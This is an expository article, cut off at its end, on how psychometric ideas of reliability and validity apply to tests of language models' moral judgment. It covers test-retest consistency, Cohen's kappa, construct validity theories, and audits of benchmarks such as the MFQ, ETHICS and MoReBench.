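# Reliability and validity in tests of language models' moral judgment

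## What do reliability and validity mean for a test of moral judgment?

A test of moral judgment for a language model consists of dilemmas or statements, a prompt that presents them, an answer format and a rule for turning the answers into a score. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, such a score is judged by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the score stays the same when only things that should not matter change, such as the time of the test or the random numbers that help pick the model's words. Validity is how far evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the property it is named after. Psychologists developed both ideas for testing people, and *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the growing literature that applies them to language models.

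One case shows why reliability and validity both matter. On the forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, a narrator describes a girlfriend of three years who drinks tea and coffee although caffeine gives her debilitating anxiety. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. The narrator wants to know who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) presented this story and 2,938 others to four models. For this story, three models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

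People draw different claims from a verdict like that. The narrowest is that the model gave this answer on this occasion, and only that claim follows from the transcript. Anyone who publishes the result also assumes that the model would answer the same way tomorrow, and probably also if the narrator had chosen slightly different words. Both assumptions are about reliability. A journalist might write that the model is lenient, or that it ranks a partner's autonomy above her health. A company building a counseling product wants to predict what the model will tell users who never ask about fault. These are claims about validity, and repeating the question many times will not establish them.

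In psychology, a construct is the property a test is meant to measure, such as leniency or the weight given to fairness. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they use an instrument, meaning the complete measuring procedure: items, prompt, answer format and scoring rule.

### The usual instruments

Respondents to a Likert questionnaire rate their agreement with statements on a numbered scale. For moral questions, researchers most often borrow the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which is based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that human morality has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, and in the other half they rate their agreement with an opinion. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and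 pro-life women* gives "It can never be right to kill a human being" as an example of a care item, and a statement that men and women have different roles to play in society as an example of an authority item. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, and the respondent's score on a foundation is the average of its six answers, as *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* sets out. A revised version, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and six subscales because it divides fairness into proportionality and equality, as *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes.

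Forced-choice vignettes tell a short story and make the model pick from a fixed set of verdicts, as in the case of the Earl Grey. Labeled benchmarks add an answer key, usually from human annotators, and the score is the share of items on which the model matches it. Free-text instruments let the model answer in its own words, and a person or another model scores the answer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models the MFQ, which has fixed response options, and also asked them for free-text advice on problems such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the advice upheld the moral foundation at stake.

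### Reliability in classical test theory

The standard definition of reliability comes from classical test theory, which treats every observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that would emerge if the same respondent could take the same test endlessly without memory or fatigue. The error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score, so the variances add up, and reliability is the true part's share of the total:

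reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E))

A reliability of 1 means that all the observed differences are real, and 0 means that they are all noise. The value depends on the group of respondents or objects that the instrument is supposed to tell apart. Suppose that the fairness scores of twenty assorted models have a true variance of 0.64 and an error variance of 0.16. Reliability is then 0.64/0.80, or 0.80. If the same instrument, with the same error variance, is used on twenty near-identical releases from one developer, with a true variance of only 0.04, reliability falls to 0.04/0.20, or 0.20. *We need to talk about reliability* makes the general point that even an extremely accurate measure cannot tell apart individuals whose scores are almost the same.

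True scores can't be observed, so researchers estimate reliability from some form of repetition. Test-retest reliability comes from giving the same instrument to the same respondents twice. Researchers wait weeks before retesting people so that memory fades, but they can retest a model within seconds. The model's result depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that at temperature 0 a model always chooses the most probable word, which makes retest consistency nearly perfect, but that this may also be the setting least like ordinary use. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their unaltered stories three times at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 returned three identical verdicts in 96.1% of the stories and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. The remaining stories give each model's noise floor, which is how often its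 verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same.

Parallel-forms reliability compares two versions of an instrument that ought to be equivalent. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase every questionnaire item, corrected the results by hand, and gave both versions to the models and to 150 Americans. The human comparison matters because people also change some of their answers when the wording changes, and a model should not have to be more consistent than they are. Parallel-forms reliability is lower when a model shows prompt sensitivity, meaning that its answers change with the wording or layout of a question whose content stays the same.

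Internal consistency needs only one sitting. If six items all tap fairness, respondents who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

and which rises as the items move together. The MFQ is not outstanding by this measure even with people. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* gives alphas from 0.65 for fairness to 0.84 for purity, and the Polish version in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reached only 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.70.

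Agreement between raters matters whenever someone has to interpret free text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models respond to some dilemmas without any answer format, then used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the responses into five verdicts. On a validation set of 59 responses, two human raters agreed 67.8% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one of them on 47.5% of the responses and with the other on 55.9%. A free-text score therefore includes the scorer's errors as well as the respondent's, and with categories this fine, the scorer contributes a sizable share.

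### Why unchanged answers are not a reliability coefficient

Raw percentages of agreement have a well-known defect, which is that raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned categories at random but used each one at the same overall rate. To get p_e, one multiplies the two raters' rates for each category and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two models as judges of other models' answers and found that they preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 questions (76%). Kappa was only 0.51, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the questions.

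Correcting for chance matters most when almost every judgment falls in one category. Two reviewers checked whether 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One reviewer said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. Observed agreement is 0.98. Chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02, which is also 0.98, so kappa is zero. When the same reviewers judged whether the edits had preserved the core conflict, both said yes to all 100, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero). Because there were hardly any bad edits to find, the data contain no evidence that the reviewers could tell a good edit from a bad one. The kappa results also don't show that the reviewers were careless or that the edits were bad.

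Statisticians who work on medical measurement distinguish agreement from reliability. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability as the ability of the scores to differentiate among subjects. Papers on language models mostly report agreement and call it reliability. Jung and colleagues, for example, define consistency as the fraction of responses that stay the same when the prompt is varied. Many other papers report its complement, the flip rate, or the share of verdicts that change.

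A model that always picks option A will match its own answers 100% of the time on a second run, but those answers carry no information about the dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options would reveal this. A model that answers "no one is at fault" for every story would pass that check, and its answers would also survive rewording and nearly any other change a tester might make. Because its answers have zero variance across dilemmas, its reliability coefficient is undefined, even though all of its answers stay the same.

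Conversely, reliability can be high even when a model does not usually repeat its exact answer. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate the morality of items many times on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so it cannot usually have repeated a rating exactly. Yet the reliability of its average ratings rounded to 1.00, because ratings differed far more between items than within any single item.

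The share of unchanged answers is still useful because it directly measures how likely a second try is to give a different verdict, which a reliability coefficient does not. However, it cannot replace a reliability coefficient in psychometric formulas.

Some studies of models do report true reliability coefficients. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer two survey questions as each of 340 people, ten times per person. It then computed the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variance that comes from differences between the simulated people. The correlation ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on the other. Even 0.60 is informative in a way that the percentage of repeated answers is not, because a model that always gave all 340 people the same answer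 would have a perfect repeat rate but could not reach 0.60.

### Four kinds of evidence for validity

Lin, following the professional standards for psychological testing, treats validity as an argument for one particular interpretation of a score, so a test validated for American undergraduates has to be validated again for language models. No single coefficient can establish validity. Psychologists disagree about what ultimately makes an interpretation of a score true, but they largely agree on which evidence to collect.

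Content validity is the extent to which a test's items cover the construct it is meant to measure. A moral reasoning test consisting only of variations on the trolley problem, in which the respondent decides whether to sacrifice one person to save several, leaves out most of what people mean by moral reasoning, such as reasoning about promises, loyalty, honesty, and care for a sick parent. A tester can usually spot a gap like this by reading the items, before testing any model.

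Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. If the MFQ measures the weight a model gives to authority, models with high authority scores should also tend to advise users against defying their bosses.

Discriminant validity requires that measures of different constructs can be told apart. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, empathy, well-being and other matters. A single statistical dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it above 0.50 in absolute value. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily experience, and partly how socially desirable the statements were. Someone who looked only at the empathy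 scores would have seen clear differences between models and could easily have taken them for differences in empathy.

*Remapping the foundations of morality* notes that many hundreds of studies had used the MFQ, although no published model of its structure, including the five-foundation one, fitted human answers well. Muddled foundation scores from a language model may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the language model.

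Criterion validity means that the score predicts something outside the test. For a moral test of a language model, the natural criterion is the model's behavior in realistic tasks, and Jung and colleagues call this ecological validity. The company with the counseling product needs this kind of evidence. It is also the hardest kind to collect, because somebody has to decide which behavior counts and then measure that behavior reliably.

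### The ceiling that reliability sets

Convergent and criterion evidence usually takes the form of a correlation, and unreliable measurement holds correlations down. Write r_xx and r_yy for the reliabilities of two measures, and r_xy for the correlation between their observed scores. If the errors of the two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by √(r_xx × r_yy). A correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so

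r_xy ≤ √(r_xx × r_yy)

If a moral questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81 and a behavioral task has a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling on the correlation between their scores is the product of the square roots, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.36 across models would then imply a correlation of 0.36/0.72, or 0.50, between the true scores. In Lin's example, an inventory with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 with a perfectly measured criterion. Lin says the reliability of established human instruments is usually 0.70 to 0.90.

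Reliability is necessary for validity in this sense. A score that is pure noise has a reliability of zero, so by the formula it cannot correlate with anything.

High reliability permits a high correlation but does not guarantee one, because an instrument can be wrong in the same way every time. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which repeatedly shows its maximum reading and gives little information about how hot the water is. Bias that a model has absorbed from its training text likewise pushes every score in one direction, and retesting cannot reveal it. *Value Entanglement* may be an example. Its moral ratings were almost perfectly reproducible, but its central finding is that some of the models conflate different kinds of good. Internal consistency can mislead too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues,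 2025) found that questionnaire items contain wording that reveals the construct being measured, so a model can answer all of them in the same approved way. The consistency disappeared when the study instead examined the probabilities with which models generate responses.

In a much older example, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's honesty and also took a word-association test of it. The peer ratings had a reliability of 0.80 and the test had one of 0.38, which allows a correlation of up to 0.55. The two measures correlated at only 0.12. Noise in the word-association test explains some of this weak correlation, but far from all of it. The honesty ratings also correlated at 0.74 with the children's ratings of courtesy, almost as high as the honesty ratings'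 own reliability. The classmates were probably rating, consistently, something closer to general approval than to honesty.

### Reliability and validity on one scale

Campbell and Fiske concluded from such data that reliability and validity are both agreement between measurements of the same trait. Reliability is agreement when the methods are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when they are as different as possible. This account fits language models unusually well. Because similarity is a matter of degree, reliability and validity are regions on a continuum. Comparing two halves of a test and repeating the test immediately are both traditional forms of reliability, but the first is slightly closer to validity because the items in the two halves are not quite the same.

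Evidence about a model's moral verdicts ranges from reliability to validity as the tests being compared become more different. Running the same prompt twice measures reliability. The tests differ progressively more when the prompt is paraphrased, the options are reordered, a different questionnaire on the same construct is used, or the questionnaire is replaced with a set of vignettes. The most different test is to observe what the model does when a user brings it a problem and nobody mentions morality. Agreement between more different tests is harder to obtain but more persuasive. A paper that shows stable answers over twenty paraphrases provides useful evidence, but mainly of reliability.

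The same idea explains why agreement between two questionnaires can make both look more valid than they are. Campbell and Fiske call every test a trait-method unit, a combination of some content and a way of asking about it, and both affect the score. If a model tends to agree with whatever statement it reads, its scores on two agree-or-disagree questionnaires will rise together for that reason alone. The errors in the two scores are then related, which violates an assumption of the ceiling formula, and the observed correlation can overstate the real one. To separate the effects of trait and method, Campbell and Fiske propose the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which several traits are each measured by several methods.

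### Who is the respondent?

All of these definitions require respondents. When people take a test, each person is a respondent, but with a language model there are at least three options. The respondent may be the model itself, with repeated runs as repeated measurements of it. Jung and colleagues take this view. They run each model five times and leave out Cronbach's alpha because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Alternatively, each run may count as a respondent, which makes one model a population. The respondent may also be a model together with a persona, a description of someone for the model to play.

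Lin regards language models as neither individuals nor populations in the ordinary sense, and warns against analyzing 1,000 completions as though they were 1,000 participants. If a model blames the narrator in 60% of 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate is precise for that model under that prompt. But those runs can't show whether models that score high on a questionnaire also behave differently, because the sample size for that question is the number of models. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.79, and the true uncertainty is greater when several models belong to the same family.

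Personas let a researcher simulate as many respondents as needed, but they change what the scores describe. The intraclass correlations of up to 0.98 in the survey simulation show that a model can keep 340 described people apart, but not whether it has any stable view of its own. The amount of description also matters, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) varies it experimentally, using five levels of persona disclosure and a narrative variant.

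Leaving the persona out of the prompt does not solve the problem either. Plisiecki and colleagues gave their questionnaires under three instructions: one named no respondent, one asked for the answers of a typical human, and one asked the model to answer as itself. On some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, the models disagreed with one another much more when the prompt named no respondent than when it asked for a typical human's answers. Some apparent differences in character between models may therefore be differences in whom they took the questions to be about.

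Researchers can also treat the models as raters and the dilemmas as the items being rated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) does this with five models and 100 scenarios. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters) of 0.78 when the models answer immediately and 0.79 when they reason first. The models therefore rate the scenarios in much the same way, but models trained on overlapping text could agree this closely and still share the same mistakes.

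## What is a test of moral judgment supposed to measure?

Researchers use the phrase "moral judgment" for at least four constructs, and the story about the Earl Grey could be a test item for any of them. The first is agreement with human verdicts, on which a model scores well if it blames whomever most people blame. The second is the model's priorities among values, such as regularly ranking a partner's autonomy above her health, whether or not people share that ranking. The third is skill in moral reasoning, which is the ability to notice what matters in the story, such as the girlfriend's anxiety and her right to choose her own drink, and to argue from there to a defensible conclusion. The fourth is moral competence, which, as recent philosophical work uses the term, also requires that the model reach its verdict because of the considerations that matter.

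These constructs call for different evidence:

| Construct | Evidence that would support the claim | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | Matches with a representative sample of people, on cases absent from the training text | Matches with a few annotators on well-known dilemmas |
| Priorities among values | The same ranking across many conflicts between those values and across several instruments | A high average on one questionnaire |
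| Skill in moral reasoning | Good expert ratings for each step: which features the model notices, how it weighs them, whether its conclusion follows | Acceptable verdicts |
| Moral competence | Verdicts that change with the morally relevant facts, ignore the irrelevant ones, and depend on the reasons the model gives | Persuasive justifications |

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, formalize part of this. Their "moral value problem" is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a moral question q. Their "moral norm problem" is to take a question q and a moral theory T, and produce a judgment j with a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of T and the morally relevant features of q. Success at one does not imply success at the other. A model could predict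 exactly how Americans would divide over the Earl Grey without being able to justify any verdict, and a model that applied Kant's ethics flawlessly would mispredict every population that disagrees with Kant.

Researchers can easily mistake a measure of values for a measure of moral reasoning, as the MFQ's care items show. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, even to reduce the total harm. A virtue ethicist considers what a compassionate person would do. All three could score high on care and still disagree about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, so a high care score reveals very little about how a model would reason through the case. Kierans and colleagues find this mistake in the LLM Ethics Benchmark (Jiao et al., 2025), whose definition of moral reasoning includes weighing considerations and applying principles,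 but whose scoring relies on patterns of moral foundations. The criticism concerns what researchers claim about the scores, so it doesn't apply to those who report them as value priorities.

The word "competence" also has an older meaning, which can mislead readers. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, which consists of two dilemmas with 12 statements each. The test builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral thinking develops in stages, and competence here means judging consistently in line with those stages. A high score would not show competence in the newer, philosophical sense.

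### Performance and competence

The newer sense owes much to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues. Its central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This account of the distinction comes from UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors teaches.

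Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party. A model that has learned only the rule against lying will answer most test questions about lying correctly but misjudge the lie about the surprise party. If its training data also included that case, it will judge it correctly too, and the tester will not learn why it answered correctly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", Haas and colleagues' term for the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

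Haas and colleagues therefore want unfamiliar test cases that make it hard for a model to guess the expected answer. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to systematically vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of each case, and to repeat it in different wordings and formats. A competent model would change its verdict only in response to the morally relevant details.

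The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every decision it might face in allocating organ transplants. If the model gives acceptable verdicts in a test, the tester can make predictions about similar cases. If the tester also knows that the model responds to the right considerations, they have some reason to trust it in different cases. This is why Haas and colleagues regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

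Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is much more favorable, judging current systems probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It recommends that doubters put their own dilemmas to a capable model. Such conversations can be impressive, but they are evidence of performance rather than moral competence. Joshua May, the Birmingham philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though future ones might, and says that tests for it do not exist yet. If so, there is no test evidence to support either a confident claim that current systems have moral competence or a confident denial.

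In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) divide competence differently, into understanding moral concepts and reasons, and acting on that understanding. They concentrate on understanding, but warn that it does not predict behavior in language models. Their survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 found that researchers had tested little of this. All but one evaluated verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. Only 33 elicited justifications, and none investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict, which is the central evidence for competence in Haas and colleagues' sense.

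The main criticism in the survey is that tests rarely measure moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the facts that bear on a moral question. Whoever writes a short vignette has already removed most of the irrelevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99% of the model's work and grading it on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but they found only one paper that had models extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

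Moral sensitivity is difficult to measure on a large scale because using a language model to grade the answers assumes that the grader already has that ability. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) instead checks whether the features a model identifies as morally relevant stay the same when the story changes in ways that should not matter morally. Failing this check shows a defect in moral sensitivity, but a model can still pass while picking out the wrong features every time, so stability is only one part of competence.

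### Three accounts of construct validity

Even after researchers choose a construct, such as skill in moral reasoning, they need to know what would make a score a valid measure of it. Psychologists have given different answers, and Freiesleben (2026) compares three of them in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. MoReBench, by Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), is a useful benchmark to try them out on. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, written by philosophers. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model checks whether the analysis meets each criterion. One criterion might be that the analysis lists the people affected.

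Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning ability in humans, for example, should rise with working memory and be mostly unrelated to emotional intelligence. To validate a test, researchers write down the relations they expect and check whether the scores fit them.

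MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that benchmarks of scientific and mathematical reasoning don't predict MoReBench scores. This result counts against MoReBench if moral reasoning is largely general reasoning applied to moral questions, but in its favor if moral reasoning is a separate skill. Unless researchers state beforehand how they expect moral reasoning to relate to other abilities, they can explain any correlation after the fact.

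Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted the emphasis from what a construct is to what people infer from a score. In their view, validity depends on whether evidence supports every step from the score to its interpretation and use. Lin's view of validity as an argument for one interpretation belongs to this tradition. A company that chooses a model for its counseling product by MoReBench score makes four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: that the judge model applies the criteria correctly, that the rubrics capture good moral analysis, that a model's written analysis shows what it can do, and that the skill carries over to conversations with distressed users.

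Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, challenge two of them. To test whether written analyses reveal a model's ability, they asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's rubrics contained 88.0% of the content of the human rubrics, although its written analyses had scored only 68.2%. The gap was wider for the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B, which scored 86.2% on rubrics and 53.5% on analyses. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics violated MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

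These results show convincingly that a model can score low on MoReBench and still identify the relevant considerations. They are weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the comparison counts how many of the philosophers' points appear in a model's rubric and does not penalize superfluous ones. It also hardly separates strong models from weak ones, since LLaMA 3.1 8B scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.6%). Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing the considerations from organizing them into a sound argument.

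Denny Borsboom's causal account, from 2004, has the strictest requirements. The construct must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. MoReBench would be valid on this account only if each model had something in it that is its moral reasoning ability, and models scored differently because they differed in that ability. Researchers could look for it by altering a model's internal workings and seeing whether its scores change, but Freiesleben notes that such work has so far mostly explained narrow behaviors, such as addition.

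The causal account is also a reason to look for other causes of differences in score. Kierans and colleagues point out that MoReBench adjusts for length to avoid rewarding wordiness, which favors short answers that meet the criteria without showing much reasoning. To that extent, differences in style cause differences in score. The 18.4-point gain from rewriting the rubrics is less of a problem for this account than it first appears, because the differences between models would be unchanged if every model gained equally.

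Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. It does not require believing that a model literally possesses moral reasoning as an inner attribute, and it gives more guidance than Messick and Kane's on what the construct means. It is difficult to apply to moral tests because someone has to supply the network. Freiesleben's worked example is general reasoning, where psychologists have a well-supported theory of how human abilities relate. The problems with the MFQ's five-foundation structure suggest that moral psychology offers much less to build on. The accounts are partly compatible, since a researcher could use a network to define moral reasoning and a Kane-style argument to defend a particular use of the score.

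### Do the items contain the construct?

On any of these accounts, a test of moral reasoning needs items that call for moral reasoning. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both professionally trained as philosophers, checked the content validity of the ETHICS benchmark. They described it as probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical capabilities of language models. They relabeled 100 random items from each of three categories, named after utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics.

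Each utilitarianism item is a pair of scenarios, one of which is supposed to be more pleasant. The two philosophers disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 19% of the pairs. They also found that 18% of the items in another category, deontology, did not test ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer them. Necessary context was missing from 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items.

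A model that agreed with the philosophers on every sampled pair would have scored 81% on utilitarianism. To score higher, it would have had to reproduce labels they disputed, so above roughly 80%, a higher score need not mean better judgment. The philosophers disputed 19 of the 100 sampled pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 28% for the share of disputed labels. The audit doesn't report how often the two philosophers agreed with each other.

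Their conceptual objection is that ETHICS does not test whether a model understands the differences between moral theories, and it would hold even if every label were correct. Ranking scenarios by pleasantness tests hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, which many utilitarians reject. The deontology items test whether a model can follow rules, but rule utilitarians follow rules too. They differ from deontologists in choosing rules by their consequences, and the items don't test how rules are chosen. Every major moral theory also has a place for character traits, so recognizing traits does not show an understanding of virtue ethics.

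Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin recommend instruments such as the MFQ-2 as a better starting point, since its developers paid close attention to construct validity across cultures. This is sensible advice for measuring value priorities, but following it to measure moral reasoning would repeat the confusion that Kierans and colleagues describe.

Benchmarks on other subjects have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even by a generous count that included, for example, authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty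 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

In their review, Bean and colleagues advise measuring each component of a construct separately. This is especially relevant to moral competence, because a model could get a mediocre overall score either by overlooking important facts or by noticing them all and reasoning badly.

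### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured five components of moral judgment in two experiments. Six language models and, in each experiment, 22 members of the public read a story and listed its morally relevant features. They gave each feature a weight, explained why it mattered, reached an overall judgment and said what further information would help.

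To score the answers, the researchers recruited 590 online assessors for one experiment and 586 for the other. The assessors saw two answers at a time and chose the better one on each component. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score β for each language model, with the public's answers fixed at zero. The probability that a language model's answer beats the human one is

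P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

so a β of 0.33 means winning about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means winning about 41%.

One experiment used 12 ready-made vignettes from published research. For the other, the researchers took narratives from an unpublished database, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language that might give the answer away, and let an independent moral philosopher choose the best 12. In these new stories, the relevant features stood among irrelevant details. The scores for identifying morally relevant features were as follows ("n.s." means no significant difference from the public):

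| Model | Ready-made vignettes | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | n.s. |
| o1 | 0.24 | n.s. |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | n.s. | −0.21 |

On the ready-made vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the public on any component. Three models were better at weighting the features and four at identifying missing information, but only GPT-4o was better at giving reasons and only Llama 3.3 at reaching a clear conclusion. On the new stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.34) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.17) also did worse than the public on weighting. There were no significant differences in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at identifying missing information. The models therefore did worse only at finding and weighing the relevant facts, which readers of a ready-made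 vignette largely don't have to do.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. The reversal supports this, but its cause is uncertain. The new stories had fewer cues than the old ones and could not have appeared in the models' training data. Either difference could have lowered the scores. Presenting the same new stories with and without the irrelevant details would help separate the two explanations.

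The human standard was also unusually high, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. "Worse than humans" therefore means worse than a hand-picked answer from a member of the public. The selection was similar in both experiments, so it cannot easily explain the reversal.

It is also unclear whether the assessors could recognize good moral reasoning. In the experiment with the new stories, they rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday problems, or lay assessors may not notice it. On average, about 72% of assessors sided with the majority on the ready-made vignettes and 73% on the new stories. Agreement was weaker than these percentages suggest, because with the planned eight assessors per comparison, coin flips would produce about 64%.

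All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the experiments are better evidence about ready-made vignettes than about current models. Zhu and Lazar's more favorable results come from newer models working on MoReBench's curated dilemmas. These results do not show whether a current model would notice a moral problem buried in a long email thread about something else.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

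Another way to isolate reasoning is to remove the dilemma. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts reviewed the arguments and kept about two-thirds. The models under test then had to supply either the conclusion of an argument or its premises.

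One argument concerns a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine. But refusing is not irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves. The model should conclude that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself. The design is attractive because the model can reach this conclusion regardless of what it would choose for itself.

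A judge model compared the answers with the reference arguments and calculated F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the answer includes. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of a possible 1. Published alone, these scores would have looked like proof that models reason poorly about ethics.

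Kierans and colleagues found that much of the shortfall came from the task. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one, which lowered their precision. When a reference claim had two parts and a model stated them separately, the judge could give no credit. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Clearer instructions about scoring and length raised the average of five newer models from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 still led the others by about 0.09.

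In the follow-up experiments, removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, presumably because the models already knew these famous arguments. A high score may therefore reflect memory of philosophical texts as well as the ability to see what follows from what. There is no human baseline yet, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa = 0.52). The design is promising as a test of moral reasoning, but it needs arguments that the models have not read.

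### Can a test be valid if morality has no agreed answers?

A skeptic might say that testing moral judgment is futile because morality has no answer key. Snoswell and colleagues accept much of that premise. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral problems, and that evaluators should stop looking for a ground truth except in extreme cases.

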